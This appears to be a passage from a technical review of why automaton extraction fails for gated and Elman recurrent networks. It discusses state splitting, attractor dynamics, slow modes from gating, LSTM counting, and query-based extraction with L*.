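Suppose the neuron for the current state is near 1 and those for all other states are near 0. When a symbol leads to a new state, the neuron for that state receives about $H-H/2=H/2$. The neuron for the old state receives about $-3H/2$, and the rest receive about $-H/2$. With $H=6.3$, the sigmoid turns these inputs into about 0.96, 0.0001 and 0.04, so the neuron for the new state is near 1 and the others are again near 0.

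If $H$ is large enough, high and low values settle at two stable levels instead of drifting towards the middle. For a signal that passes from one neuron to the next without interference, $H$ must be above 4. In a full network, the low values of the other neurons add up and may require a larger $H$. Omlin and Giles encoded a random 100-state DFA in 101 neurons and tested it on 1,000 random strings of 1,000 symbols each. Accuracy was poor for small $H$ and rose sharply as $H$ increased from 5 to 6. The network made no errors when $H$ was above 6.3.

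*On the Computational Complexity and Formal Hierarchy of Second Order Recurrent Neural Networks* (Mali, Kifer and colleagues, 2023) restates this result as a theorem that a second-order network with $n+1$ neurons of limited precision can simulate any $n$-state DFA. It also mistakenly states that first-order networks, such as the Elman network, need at least $2mn-m+3$ neurons for a DFA with $m$ symbols. Omlin and Giles had given a similar formula, $2mn-m+3n$, as the largest number of neurons that one first-order construction would need, not as a minimum for all first-order networks. For parity, the stated minimum is 9, but two hidden neurons and an output neuron are enough.

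Horne and Hush point out that a construction Marvin Minsky published in the 1960s needs a number of threshold neurons only proportional to the number of states, so the saving in neurons is smaller than Mali and colleagues suggest. The networks in the 2018 comparison had more neurons than they needed anyway, so the number of codes a network uses for each state matters more for clustering than this saving.

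### Why Elman networks split states

Goudreau, Giles and colleagues (1994), in *First-Order Versus Second-Order Single-Layer Recurrent Neural Networks*, studied networks whose neurons output only 0 or 1. They showed that second-order networks are strictly more powerful than first-order networks when neither has an output layer. With an output layer, a first-order network can implement any DFA, but only by state splitting, replacing a state with two equivalent states that have different codes.

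Parity shows why splitting is necessary. Suppose an Elman network had exactly one code for Even and one for Odd. Some neuron must have different values in the two codes. As in the one-neuron network, a 0 would have to keep the order of those values and a 1 would have to reverse it. This is impossible because each symbol only adds a constant to the neuron's input, and that constant is the same for both old states. The argument holds for any number of neurons, and for sigmoid and tanh as well as thresholds.

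Another way to see the problem is that the new parity is the exclusive-or of the old parity $s$ and the symbol $x$: it is 1 if exactly one of them is 1. A single threshold neuron cannot compute exclusive-or. *Universal Construction and Exact Self-Reproduction in Ternary McCulloch-Pitts Networks* (2026) gives the standard solution, which takes two layers of neurons. An Elman network has only one layer per step, but it can do half of the work in one step and the rest in the next:

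$$h_1=[s+x\ge 1],\qquad h_2=[s+x\ge 2],\qquad s=h_1-h_2.$$

The square brackets stand for 1 if the condition is true and 0 otherwise. The network does not store $s$ in a neuron of its own, since the recurrent weights can compute $h_1-h_2$ at the start of the next step. The four possible steps are:

| Old state | Symbol | New code $(h_1,h_2)$ | New state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 0 | (0, 0) | Even |
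| Even | 1 | (1, 0) | Odd |
| Odd | 0 | (1, 0) | Odd |
| Odd | 1 | (1, 1) | Even |

The network has two codes for the even state, depending on how it reached that state. With the code for the odd state, these are the three places from the earlier clustering example, where $K=2$ failed and $K=3$ gave the correct automaton. Goudreau and Giles (1993), in *On recurrent neural networks and representing finite-state recognizers*, pointed out that for some problems such a network must implement a larger machine than the minimal DFA.

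State splitting alone does not explain why the Elman networks failed completely in 2018. Wang and colleagues read the answer from a hidden neuron, with no output layer, and first-order networks are weakest in that setup. But they also ended each string with a marker, which gave the network an extra step, and Goudreau and Giles list an extra step among the remedies.

With this extra step, five threshold neurons are enough for grammar 5. Two pairs of neurons track the parity of the 0s and of the 1s, and the fifth fires at the marker if both counts are even. This network has nine codes, and $K$ went up to 15, so the limit on $K$ would have allowed a tidy Elman solution.

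However, trained networks may use more codes than necessary. Muškardin and colleagues found that k-means generally needed at least four times as many clusters as the minimal DFA has states, and concluded that networks seem to learn non-minimal representations. That ratio is for Elman networks, LSTMs and GRUs combined. At four times, grammar 5 would need 16 clusters, just over the limit in the 2018 comparison, but grammar 6 would need only 12.

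In 2019, Wang and colleagues analysed networks without a nonlinearity. A second-order network can then copy any DFA by using the DFA's own matrices. An Elman network must use the same matrix $V$ for every symbol, and the best choice is a weighted average of the DFA's matrices. This average is exact only if all symbols have the same matrix, in which case the DFA can respond only to the length of a string. For parity, an equal average of $A_0$ and $A_1$ has ½ in every position, so after one symbol Even and Odd both become (½, ½) and the parity is lost. Real Elman networks are less limited because they have a nonlinearity, which the two-neuron solution depends on.

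Wang and colleagues reported a similar limit for the MI-RNN, but that limit depends on giving each state its own neuron. If Even is coded as 1 and Odd as −1, a single MI-RNN neuron can track parity without a nonlinearity. It keeps its value when it reads a 0 and multiplies it by −1 when it reads a 1. A linear Elman network cannot do this with any choice of codes. The MI-RNN's second place in the 2018 comparison therefore fits the idea that multiplication helps.

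A training experiment in the same paper also supports the idea. Wang and colleagues trained a network with both second-order (multiplicative) and Elman terms on grammar 3, using two different ranges of starting weights. In both cases the second-order weights dominated the training, while the other weights hardly changed.

### Gates also multiply

If multiplication makes states easier to separate, gated networks should have an advantage over Elman networks. Mali and colleagues class the LSTM as first-order, and *Stability Analysis of Various Symbolic Rule Extraction Methods from Recurrent Neural Network* classes both the LSTM and the GRU that way. Each gate adds its inputs as an Elman network does, but it then multiplies the state, so the current symbol can change how the old state carries over.

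This is enough for a GRU to compute parity with a single neuron. When the input is 0, the update gate $z_t$ is 1 and the hidden state stays the same. When the input is 1, the update gate is 0 and the reset gate is 1, so the hidden state becomes $\tanh(-2h_{t-1})$. If the neuron starts at 0.9575, which is a solution of $h=\tanh(2h)$, each 1 switches it between 0.9575 and −0.9575.

Real gates only come close to 0 and 1, but this does little harm. Suppose that when the input is 0, the update gate is $\sigma(10)$, about 0.99995, and the reset gate is near 0. A thousand 0s in a row would lower the hidden state from 0.9575 to about 0.915, and the next 1 would take it to −0.950, restoring almost all of its original magnitude.

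The three solutions for parity compare as follows:

| Network | Neurons | Codes for Even | Codes for Odd | Smallest $K$ that works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second-order | 2 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 2 |
| Elman, with thresholds | 2 | (0, 0) and (1, 1) | (1, 0) | 3 |
| GRU | 1 | 0.9575 | −0.9575 | 2 |

The one-neuron LSTM with an open output gate also has one code for each state. So both gated networks can represent parity as cleanly as a second-order network and more cleanly than any Elman network can.

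The same holds for grammar 5, one of the grammars on which GRUs failed. One GRU neuron can switch sign on each 0 and keep its value on each 1, while a second neuron does the reverse. Together they have four well-separated codes, one for each state of the minimal DFA. *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) cites a proof that GRUs have the same expressive power as DFAs, so a GRU can in principle represent any regular language.

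A trained GRU will not necessarily use such a tidy solution. If the update gate is always 0 and the reset gate always 1, a GRU becomes a tanh Elman network and can split states in the same way. A second-order network can also imitate an Elman network by holding one neuron constant, so that its weights supply the constant that each symbol adds. The update rule prevents some layouts, such as one code per state for parity in an Elman network, but gated and second-order networks can use either tidy or untidy ones. Whether GRUs and LSTMs are harder to extract from therefore depends on which layout training produces.

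## The view that gated networks settle into their states too slowly

Besides having a separate region for each automaton state, a network has to keep its hidden states inside those regions. Two strings that lead to the same automaton state rarely give exactly the same hidden state, and the difference may grow or shrink as the network reads more symbols. On the dynamical view, a good ungated network shrinks this difference quickly, so its hidden states form tight clusters. A gated network shrinks it slowly, because a gate that preserves the old state also preserves any error in it. The clusters then spread out, and k-means may fail to separate them.

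### Attractors, contraction and saturation

An ungated neuron that reads the same symbol repeatedly might have the update $h' = \tanh(2h)$. Its fixed points, the values that the update leaves unchanged, are 0, 0.9575 and −0.9575. Near a fixed point, each step multiplies the neuron's distance from that point by about the slope of the update there. The slope at 0 is 2, so the distance doubles. At 0.9575 and −0.9575 the slope is 0.166, so the distance shrinks toward zero, which makes these two points attractors, meaning that nearby values converge to them. Every positive starting value converges to 0.9575 and every negative one to −0.9575, so the neuron can store one of two states indefinitely.

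An update is a contraction on a region if it brings any two points in the region closer together by at least some fixed factor. Near 0.9575, an error of 0.1 falls to about 0.017 in one step and about 0.003 in two. (Starting from 0.8575, the exact first figure is 0.020, because the slope changes a little over that distance.) The error shrinks this quickly because the neuron is saturated, meaning its input is large enough to reach the flat part of the tanh curve, where changes in the input hardly affect the output. Larger weights saturate the neuron more. With a weight of 3 instead of 2, the fixed point is 0.995 and the slope there is only 0.03.

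But contraction has to be local. If every symbol's update were a contraction over the whole state space, the network would gradually lose information about early symbols and could not compute parity on long strings. Ginn and colleagues penalized the spectral norm of their Elman networks' weight matrices, which is the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector. They hoped that a small norm would encourage attractors, and found that extraction became more robust. A norm below 1 would have been too small, because it makes an Elman network's update a contraction everywhere.

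With many neurons, a matrix called the Jacobian replaces the slope. Its entries show how much each neuron's new value changes when each old value changes slightly. A fixed point attracts nearby states if all the eigenvalues of its Jacobian are below 1 in absolute value. An eigenvalue just below 1 corresponds to a slow mode, a direction in which errors shrink very little per step.

In *Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks*, Tiňo, Horne and colleagues looked for attractors in small second-order networks. They trained a network with two recurrent neurons on a three-state machine. Where a symbol left the machine's state unchanged, repeating it took the network to an attracting fixed point. Where a symbol switched the machine between two states, repeating it took the network to an attracting orbit that alternated between two points. A three-neuron network trained on a machine with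 a cycle of five states had an attracting orbit of five points.

### What Casey's theorem requires

Casey (1996), in *The Dynamics of Discrete-Time Computation*, proved the correspondence between regions of the state space and states of the minimal DFA for networks with noise. At each step, a disturbance such as a rounding error may move the state by any distance up to some $\varepsilon > 0$. According to Tiňo and colleagues' account of the proof, the conditions are:

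- The network accepts or rejects a string according to whether the state ends in an accepting or a rejecting region, and both regions are closed, meaning that they include their own boundaries.
- The network gives the right answer whatever disturbances of size up to $\varepsilon$ occur along the way.

*DTRNN based on sigmoid units*, an online chapter on networks and automata, restates the result that the state space must then contain a separate closed region for each DFA state. Each region has a non-empty interior, so it is more than a point or a thin curve, because noise could put the state anywhere within $\varepsilon$ of where it should be and the network must work correctly from all of those points. If a symbol leaves a DFA state unchanged, the matching region must also contain an attractor for that symbol's update.

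Casey also drew the corollary that noisy networks with finitely many neurons can perform only finite-state computations. Casey (1998) admitted in *Correction to Proof That Recurrent Neural Networks Can Robustly Recognize Only Regular Languages* that his proof of it was wrong because it relied on more than the theorem had stated. The note restates the theorem more generally and proves the corollary from it.

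The theorem doesn't limit how slowly a network may settle. Attractors with slopes of 0.958 and 0.166 both satisfy it, provided the noise is small enough. Casey showed that a fine enough grid of boxes always separates the regions, but such a grid is impractical for networks as large as those in the 2018 comparison.

For an LSTM, the theorem applies to the hidden state and cell state together, so it doesn't guarantee separate regions in the hidden state alone.

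The unbounded cell state causes a further problem. Suppose an LSTM's cell value grows by 1 at every step once the network has read a 1. The network's output can then correctly indicate that a 1 has occurred, even with small disturbances, but the cell value never approaches a fixed point. So a robust network with a truly unbounded state need not have an attractor for every loop.

Strictly speaking, each trained LSTM does have a bound. Its hidden values lie between −1 and 1 and its weights are finite, so the input to a forget gate cannot exceed some number $M$. The gate therefore stays below $\sigma(M)$, and the cell value, if it starts at 0, stays below

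$$\frac{1}{1-\sigma(M)} = 1 + e^M.$$

For $M = 10$ the bound is about 22,000. If the forget gate stays at $\sigma(10)$ and the cell gains 1 per step, the cell has an attractor at that value but needs about 15,000 steps to cover half the distance to it. A string of 16 symbols is far too short for the cell to get close. The hidden state can still settle quickly, because $\tanh(c_t)$ is already 0.995 when the cell value is 3.

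### How a gate slows settling

Now add a GRU's update gate to the neuron and hold it at a constant value $z$:

$$h' = z\,h + (1-z)\tanh(2h).$$

The fixed points do not change, because at each one the candidate $\tanh(2h)$ equals the old value $h$, so any mixture of the two also equals $h$. But the slope at 0.9575 becomes $z + 0.166(1-z)$.

| Update gate $z$ | Slope | Steps to halve a small error | Largest safe disturbance per step |
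|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.166 | under 1 | 0.266 |
| 0.5 | 0.583 | 1.3 | 0.133 |
| 0.95 | 0.958 | 16 | 0.013 |
| 0.99 | 0.992 | 83 | 0.003 |
| 1 | 1 | never | 0 |

A disturbance is safe here if repeating it at every step can never push the neuron from the positive attractor to the negative side. A gate that keeps 95% of the old value makes the neuron 20 times more sensitive to disturbances. A half-open gate does little harm, so the account depends on gates that are nearly, but not completely, closed to new information.

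Slow settling also changes the shape of a cluster. Suppose the neuron is at 0.5 when the network enters a state, and the next symbols leave the automaton in that state. Without a gate, the neuron is within 0.01 of its attractor, 0.9575, after three steps. With $z = 0.95$, it reaches only 0.62 after 10 steps and 0.72 after 20. The recorded hidden states therefore form a line from 0.5 towards 0.9575, ordered by how long ago the network entered the state.

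This stretching alone would not stop k-means from separating the states, since the opposite state is on the other side of zero. It matters if the states are already close together or if many other neurons stretch as well.

### Slow modes in GRUs and LSTMs

Can, Krishnamurthy and Schwab (2020), in *Gating creates slow modes and controls phase-space complexity in GRUs and LSTMs*, worked out how common slow modes are in large gated networks with random weights. They used random matrix theory to calculate the eigenvalues of the Jacobian and checked the results against simulated networks. As the weights feeding the update gates grow, the gates behave more like switches and more eigenvalues gather near 1. In the limit, every gate is either fully open or fully closed to new information, and each closed gate contributes an eigenvalue of exactly 1. Without biases, half of the neurons in a GRU have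 closed gates in this limit. Forget gates have the same effect in an LSTM.

When the update gate is constant, Can and colleagues' formula for the largest eigenvalue has the same form as the slope above. Each equals the gate value plus its ungated value multiplied by one minus the gate value. The one-neuron calculation is therefore a fair guide to larger networks.

Krishnamurthy, Can and Schwab (2020), in *Theory of gating in recurrent neural networks*, studied a related continuous-time network. They found that switch-like update gates can make it marginally stable, meaning that disturbances in some directions neither grow nor die out. The network then has an approximate line attractor, a continuous line of states along which the state moves easily and then stays put. In a simulation, they applied an input for 10 time units. Its effect lasted long after the input ended if the input pointed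 along a slow mode, but soon vanished otherwise.

A line attractor is good for storing a running total but bad for imitating an automaton, which needs a few isolated states. If the network can stop anywhere along the line, no gaps separate its states into clusters that k-means could identify.

These results are about random networks, and training changes the weights. Can and colleagues do cite a 2019 study by Maheswaranathan and colleagues, which found that trained gated networks tend towards line attractors. But that doesn't show that networks trained on regular languages do the same, because recognizing a language such as grammar 5 doesn't require a network to preserve a continuous quantity.

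### Closed gates and slow Elman networks

A gate can also hold a state with no drift. *Emergence of robust memory manifolds* (2021) states that slow modes become exact zero modes when gates are binary, so the state does not move in those directions. This can happen in practice because, in single-precision arithmetic, the sigmoid rounds to exactly 1 once its input exceeds about 17. A GRU neuron with that gate value copies its old value exactly.

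Copying does not widen a cluster. If the neuron entered its state with a small error, the error stays just as small for as long as the gate is closed. The width of the cluster depends on how strongly the network contracts when it writes a new value, and the gate can be open at that moment. Krishnamurthy and colleagues showed that gates can also erase a state when necessary.

A network that holds a value exactly has no attractor and fails the robustness condition of Casey's theorem. If noise moves the stored value a little at every step, a fully closed gate never corrects it, and the errors add up. The network may still give perfect clusters on a computer, where copying adds no noise.

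Networks without gates can also settle slowly. An Elman neuron with the update $\tanh(1.02h)$ has attractors near 0.24 and −0.24 with a slope of about 0.96, so it settles about as slowly as the neuron with a gate at 0.95. But only weights between 1 and about 1.025 give two attractors with a slope above 0.95, whereas a gate can slow the neuron down at almost any weight. Krishnamurthy and colleagues similarly observe that ungated networks have typically needed fine-tuning or special symmetries to act as integrators.

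In Krishnamurthy and colleagues' model, switch-like gates can keep the network marginally stable over a wide range of recurrent weight strengths, up to about 6.2. Without them, the network becomes chaotic once the strength passes 2.

In *Stability of Internal States in Recurrent Neural Networks Trained on Regular Languages*, Oliva and Lago-Fernández (2020) measured how quickly Elman networks recover from disturbances. The networks had 20 neurons and were trained with noise, which pushes neurons towards saturation. For grammar 3, the hidden states formed eight tight clusters, and randomly displaced states returned to the cluster centres within a few symbols.

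In an Elman network trained without noise, by contrast, a typical neuron took values across the whole range from −1 to 1. Ordinary Elman networks may therefore also lack tight clusters, which could help explain why they did as badly as the gated networks in 2018.

Oliva and Lago-Fernández also tested the networks on strings of a million symbols, although no training string had more than 100. The Elman networks trained with noise made no errors. A standard LSTM began to fail on grammar 3 at around 300,000 symbols, and much earlier on a language that required it to remember the first symbol. The LSTM's states were therefore not perfectly stable, but it was trained without noise, so the difference may not come from its gates. An error that takes 300,000 symbols to appear could also hardly affect the clusters recorded on strings of 16.

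### Why the hardest grammars fit this account poorly

If hidden states spread out while the automaton stays in one state, extraction should suffer most on languages where the automaton often stays in the same state. In grammars 5 and 6, by contrast, every symbol changes the automaton's state, so the network always entered its current state exactly one step ago. The automata for the other five grammars all have loops that keep them in the same state, yet clustering gave good results for those grammars.

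A slow neuron is also a poor place to store the state for these two grammars. Suppose a GRU neuron has to alternate between $a$ and $-a$ on successive symbols while its update gate stays at $z$. The new value is $z$ times the old value plus $1-z$ times a candidate between −1 and 1, which limits the size of the swing:

$$a \le \frac{1-z}{1+z}.$$

When $z = 0.95$, the neuron can alternate only between values within 0.026 of zero. To alternate between clearly different values, it has to open its gate, and then it no longer settles slowly.

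The account can still hold in another form, in which a few fast neurons carry the automaton state while many slow ones record something irrelevant, such as string length. For example, in a 99-neuron GRU for grammar 5, about the size used in 2018, two neurons could store the two parities as 0.9575 or −0.9575. The other 97 could start at 0 and drift towards 1 with gates at 0.95, reaching 0.05 after one symbol and 0.56 after 16. Hidden states for the same automaton state could then be 5.0 apart, while a change of automaton state would move the two parity neurons by only 1.9.

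With $K = 4$, k-means therefore separates short prefixes from long ones rather than all four automaton states, and extraction fails. With $K = 8$, it can do both, and minimisation then merges the duplicate states. Since even $K = 15$ did not help in 2018, slow drift in one shared direction cannot have been the whole cause. The parity signal would also have had to be weaker than in this example, or the irrelevant variation larger or more complicated.

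### Whether anyone has measured the connection

In the study closest to testing this view, *First-Order Recurrent Neural Networks and Deterministic Finite State Automata* (1994), Manolios and Fanelli tested ungated first-order networks on strings much longer than the training strings. They found that a clustering-based measure correlated with the networks' stability, and concluded that, with long enough training, such networks can become true automata because of their attractors. This supports a link between attractors and clusters, but it can't show whether gates weaken that link.

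*Stability Analysis of Various Symbolic Rule Extraction Methods from Recurrent Neural Network* includes gated networks. It defines an automaton state as stable if a network that starts near the state's fixed point converges to it. Its experiments instead measure how much the accuracy of the extracted automata varies across ten random starting points for training. Accuracy varied least for second-order networks, which may be because their states settle faster or because they train more reliably.

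None of these studies both measured how fast a trained gated network settles and tried to extract an automaton from it. With the tools from Can and colleagues, one could compute the Jacobian's eigenvalues at the recorded hidden states and check whether extraction fails more often for networks with more slow modes. Grammars 5 and 6 have no self-loops, so for them the calculation would have to cover several symbols at a time, multiplying the Jacobians along the way.

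## The view that an LSTM counts, so no small automaton fits it

An LSTM's cell state has no fixed limit, so a cell can keep a running total as the network reads a string. On the counting view, extraction from LSTMs fails because a network that counts has a different state for every total, and no automaton with only a few states can reproduce it. This problem is separate from slow settling, which makes a network's states hard to find, because a counting network would have too many states even if they were easy to tell apart.

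### How an LSTM cell counts

A single cell follows $c_t = f_tc_{t-1} + i_tg_t$. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition*, showed how the gates can turn it into a counter:

| Operation | Forget gate $f_t$ | Input gate $i_t$ | Candidate $g_t$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| add 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| subtract 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| keep the total | 1 | 0 | any |
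| reset to 0 | 0 | 0 | any |

Such a cell can check whether brackets balance. It adds 1 for each opening bracket and subtracts 1 for each closing bracket, so on (()) it goes through 1, 2, 1 and 0. A string is balanced if the total ends at 0 and never falls below 0. A second cell can record whether the total ever fell below 0.

The gates and the classifier receive the total only through the hidden state. With the output gate open, totals of 0, 1, 2 and 3 give hidden values of 0, 0.762, 0.964 and 0.995. Zero is easy to recognise, but large totals are almost indistinguishable, and in single-precision arithmetic every total of 10 or more gives exactly 1. The cell still holds the exact total, so it returns to 0 after the right number of closing brackets. Weiss and colleagues therefore compared the LSTM to a counter machine, a finite automaton with counters that it can increase, decrease and compare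 with 0.

### Why bounded states count badly

A GRU's new state value is a weighted average of its old value and a candidate between −1 and 1, so it always stays in that range. The state values of an Elman network with tanh stay in the same range. Both networks can therefore count only by representing the totals with values that get closer and closer together.

A GRU neuron could, for example, count opening brackets by halving its value for each one, with an update gate of 0.5 and a candidate of 0. It could also nearly reverse each halving, because $\tanh(2h)$ is almost $2h$ when $h$ is small. Weiss and colleagues mentioned this method but thought that a GRU could not do the reversal. The method is fragile because the gate has to stay at exactly 0.5, and because after ten brackets a neuron that started at 0.1 is below 0.0001, where a tiny disturbance destroys the count.

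A network could also store the total as binary digits, one per neuron. Weiss and colleagues proved that a tanh Elman network cannot do this if each digit is the sign of a neuron and the counter has to go both up and down. As with parity, the obstacle is that switching the symbol from "up" to "down" changes a neuron's input by a fixed amount. From 1 (binary 001), the middle digit must become 1 on "up" and 0 on "down", so that amount must be negative. From 3 (binary 011), the middle digit must become 0 on "up" and 1 on "down", so the same amount must be positive.

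Any network with a fixed number of bits per neuron has finitely many states. *On the Computational Power of RNNs* (2019) proved that finite-precision Elman networks recognise exactly the regular languages. The same limit applies to LSTMs if every value has a constant number of bits, as *RNNs can generate bounded hierarchical languages with optimal memory* (2020) assumes. A single-precision cell that adds 1 at a time stops increasing at $2^{24}$, about 16.8 million. An exact automaton for a real LSTM therefore exists, but it could have millions of states.

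Unbounded counting does not require gates. Weiss and colleagues noted that an Elman network with the unbounded ReLU activation can count with two neurons, one for increments and one for decrements. The GRU has gates, but its values are bounded, so on this view it belongs with the tanh Elman network and the second-order network, and only the LSTM should be hard to extract from.

### Saturated networks

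*A Formal Hierarchy of RNN Architectures* (Merrill, Weiss and colleagues, 2020) ranks networks by how much memory they have when saturated. Saturating a network means multiplying all its weights and biases by a number $N$ and letting $N$ grow without limit. Every sigmoid then becomes 0 or 1, and every tanh becomes −1 or 1, unless its input is exactly 0.

The number of states follows from proofs that Merrill (2019), in *Sequential Neural Networks as Automata*, had given earlier. For a network with $k$ neurons and a string of $n$ symbols, the limits are:

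| Network | Possible values per neuron or cell | Possible states | Memory in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elman (tanh) | −1, 1 | $2^k$ | constant |
| GRU | −1, 0, 1 | $3^k$ | constant |
| LSTM | whole numbers from $-n$ to $n$ | $(2n+1)^k$ | grows like $\log n$ |

A saturated GRU neuron starts at 0 and at each step either keeps its old value or takes a candidate of −1 or 1, so it can only be −1, 0 or 1. An LSTM cell can move one step beyond its previous range with every symbol. After reading 100 symbols, an Elman network with ten neurons can have at most 1,024 states, a GRU of the same size 59,049, and an LSTM about $10^{23}$.

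Real networks are not saturated, and Merrill found that this affects which of them can count. Merrill trained networks with two hidden neurons to predict each next symbol in strings made of $n$ a's, $n$ b's and a final c, with $n$ up to 1,000 in training and between 2,000 and 2,200 in testing. The Elman network, the GRU and the LSTM all predicted at least 99.9% of the symbols correctly, so all three had learned to count in some way. Merrill then added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the recurrent state. Accuracy fell to 49.9% for the Elman network and 53.9% for the GRU but stayed at 99.9% for the LSTM. The theory is therefore a better description of which networks count robustly than of which can count at all.

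Merrill and colleagues' 2020 experiments compared LSTMs with another gated network that can count, not with GRUs. In a correction to the paper, they warned that a network with finitely many states can do well on test strings of the training length, because these rarely reach a total that training did not cover. Testing whether a network is counting therefore requires longer strings.

### How well trained LSTMs count

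Weiss and colleagues trained LSTMs and GRUs with ten neurons on two languages that no finite automaton can recognise exactly. Strings in the first, $a^nb^n$, have $n$ a's followed by $n$ b's, and strings in the second, $a^nb^nc^n$, continue with $n$ c's.

| Language | Largest $n$ in training | LSTM | GRU |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a^nb^n$ | 100 | correct up to $n = 256$ | accepts one b too many when $n$ is above 38 |
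| $a^nb^nc^n$ | 50 | correct up to $n = 100$ | accepts 9 a's, 10 b's and 12 c's |

They also tested the networks on 1,000 strings per language, with block lengths that differed by at most a few symbols. The LSTM classified 100% and 98.6% correctly, and the GRU 87.0% and 86.9%. Plots showed some of the LSTM's cells rising and falling steadily as counters, but the GRU had no such neurons.

The LSTM failed on longer strings because its gates never opened completely. Suppose a cell adds 0.99 for each a and subtracts 0.98 for each b. After 100 of each, the total is 1 instead of 0, so the network accepts an extra b.

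In *LSTM Networks Can Perform Dynamic Counting*, Suzgun, Gehrmann and colleagues (2019) used strings of balanced brackets, in which the number of open brackets can rise and fall many times. They trained networks with three neurons on strings of up to 50 brackets to predict which brackets could come next, and scored a string as correct only if every prediction was right. On strings of 52 to 100 brackets, the median score over ten runs was 100% for LSTMs, 84.4% for GRUs and 7.2% for Elman networks. An LSTM with a single neuron was enough for this task.

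Later studies found that the counters often fail on longer strings. In *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning* (2024), the best LSTM trained on $a^nb^n$ with $n$ up to 21 was correct up to $n = 72$, and one of its cells held an imperfect counter. *Theoretical Conditions and Empirical Failure of Bracket Counting on Long Sequences* (2023) cites an experiment by El-Naggar and colleagues in which almost all LSTMs and ReLU networks failed at 1,000 symbols.

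Dave, Giles and colleagues (2024), in *Precision, Stability, and Generalization*, questioned whether many trained LSTMs count at all. They trained networks on strings of up to 40 symbols and tested them on strings of 41 to 500. For $a^nb^nc^n$, they varied how closely the rejected strings resembled the accepted ones. The average accuracies over ten runs were:

| Network | Random rejected strings | Near misses |
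|---|---|---|
| LSTM, fully trained | 99.3% | 74.4% |
| LSTM with random weights, only the classifier trained | 93.1% | 74.5% |
| Second-order, fully trained | 99.3% | 82.1% |

Training the LSTM's recurrent weights did not improve its average accuracy on near misses, although the best trained LSTM reached 87.5%. Dave and colleagues also plotted the cells of an LSTM trained on brackets. The total changed steadily during a run of opening brackets but collapsed when a closing bracket arrived. They concluded that recurrent networks mostly work as state machines. Their results don't refute the earlier ones, since their longest test strings were more than 12 times the training length, and a slightly inaccurate counter would also fail at that length. But we can't assume that an LSTM counts just because it is able to.

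### What a counter does to extraction

For balanced brackets nested at most $d$ deep, the minimal DFA has $d+2$ states: one for each depth from 0 to $d$, and a dead state for strings that close too many brackets or go too deep. No two of these states can be merged, because adding $i$ closing brackets completes a string at depth $i$ but not one at any other depth or in the dead state.

A balanced string of length $L$ can be $L/2$ deep, so an automaton that is correct on all strings up to an even length $L$ needs $L/2+2$ states. That is 10 states for length 16, 52 for length 100 and 502 for length 1,000. If an LSTM counts perfectly, each increase in the length of the test strings exposes an error in the last automaton and requires a larger one, up to the limits of the computer's arithmetic.

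Clustering the hidden state with k-means may also merge depths 3, 4 and 5, because the counting neuron's hidden values at these depths are all within 0.005 of 1. The transition on a closing bracket would then be ambiguous.

Yellin and Weiss (2021), in *Synthesizing Context-free Grammars from Recurrent Neural Networks*, used the growing sequence of automata instead of looking for a single final one. They treated the successive hypotheses of L* as increasingly accurate approximations and looked for a rule that turns each into the next. For $a^nb^n$, the first automaton accepts only ab, the second also accepts aabb, and so on. The rule yields a context-free grammar, which can describe nested structures of any depth. Their method must tolerate noise because the automata are often inexact.

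### Why counting does not explain the 2018 results

The counting view predicts trouble for LSTMs but not for GRUs, yet in 2018 both failed on grammars 5 and 6, as did the Elman networks. Whatever made the GRUs and Elman networks fail could also have made the LSTMs fail, so counting is not needed to explain the LSTMs' failure, though it remains a possible cause.

The two grammars also don't need an unbounded count, because they depend only on remainders, modulo 2 for grammar 5 and modulo 3 for grammar 6. As a total rises, $\tanh(c)$ only rises, so a threshold on it changes the answer once, while parity has to change it at every step. Comparing the difference with 0 also fails for grammar 6, which accepts differences of 3, 6 and −3 as well as 0.

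An LSTM can compute a remainder by reversing a cell's sign, as the one-neuron LSTM for parity does, or by counting to 2 and then resetting. Either way, the cell takes only a few values, and a small automaton describes it exactly. Other cells might count something irrelevant, such as the length of the string. That could disrupt k-means clustering, much as slow drift could, but the network's outputs would still match the small automaton's.

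An LSTM could compute parity from a running total of 1s if it only had to be right on short strings. Suppose 12 cells each add 1 for every 1 in the string but start from different values, from −0.5, −1.5 and so on down to −11.5. Each cell becomes positive at a different total. If the classifier adds up their hidden values with alternating signs, the sum goes up and down as the total rises, and a single threshold gives the correct parity for up to twelve 1s. The network treats every larger total as even. The exact automaton for this network has 13 states, while the automaton for parity has 2, and the two agree on every string of up to 12 symbols.

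The LSTMs trained on grammar 5 in 2018 were large enough, and their training strings short enough, for the networks to solve it by counting. But researchers have observed counters in networks trained on counting languages, not on grammars 5 and 6. Extracting a very large automaton would not prove that a network counts, either. *Stability Analysis of Various Symbolic Rule Extraction Methods from Recurrent Neural Network* reports automata with more than 100 states for these two grammars, but from networks whose training had stopped early. A better test would be to plot the cell values of a fully trained LSTM and check whether its errors begin once the number of 0s or 1s exceeds the largest in training.

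## The view that clustering is at fault and not the network

The 2018 comparison used only one extraction method, k-means with a number of clusters chosen in advance, so the method itself may have caused the failures. Weiss and colleagues supported this view in their 2018 paper on query extraction, pointing out that grids and clustering both fix the partition of the state space before extraction begins and cannot detect when it is too coarse. Their method starts with a coarse partition and refines it where the network's outputs show that it is wrong. It extracted correct automata from gated networks, including GRUs trained on grammars 5 and 6.

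### How the network serves as a teacher

Weiss and colleagues answer membership queries by running the network. For an equivalence query, they compare L*'s current automaton with a second one they build from a partition of the network's state space. As in Omlin and Giles's procedure, each region of the partition is a state, and the first hidden state to enter a region represents the whole region. Either automaton may be wrong, but if both match the network, they must match each other.

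The comparison follows the two automata in parallel from their start states and records which L* state corresponds to each region. L* always proposes a minimal automaton, so each region should correspond to exactly one of its states. Two kinds of conflict can occur:

- The network and the L* automaton classify a string differently. That string is a counterexample, and L* uses it to improve its automaton.
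- Two strings $w_1$ and $w_2$ lead to the same region but to different L* states. Because the L* automaton is minimal, there is a suffix $s$ for which it accepts one of $w_1s$ and $w_2s$ and rejects the other. The method runs the network on both. If the network disagrees with the L* automaton on either string, that string is a counterexample. If it agrees on both, the region contains hidden states that behave differently, so the method splits it.

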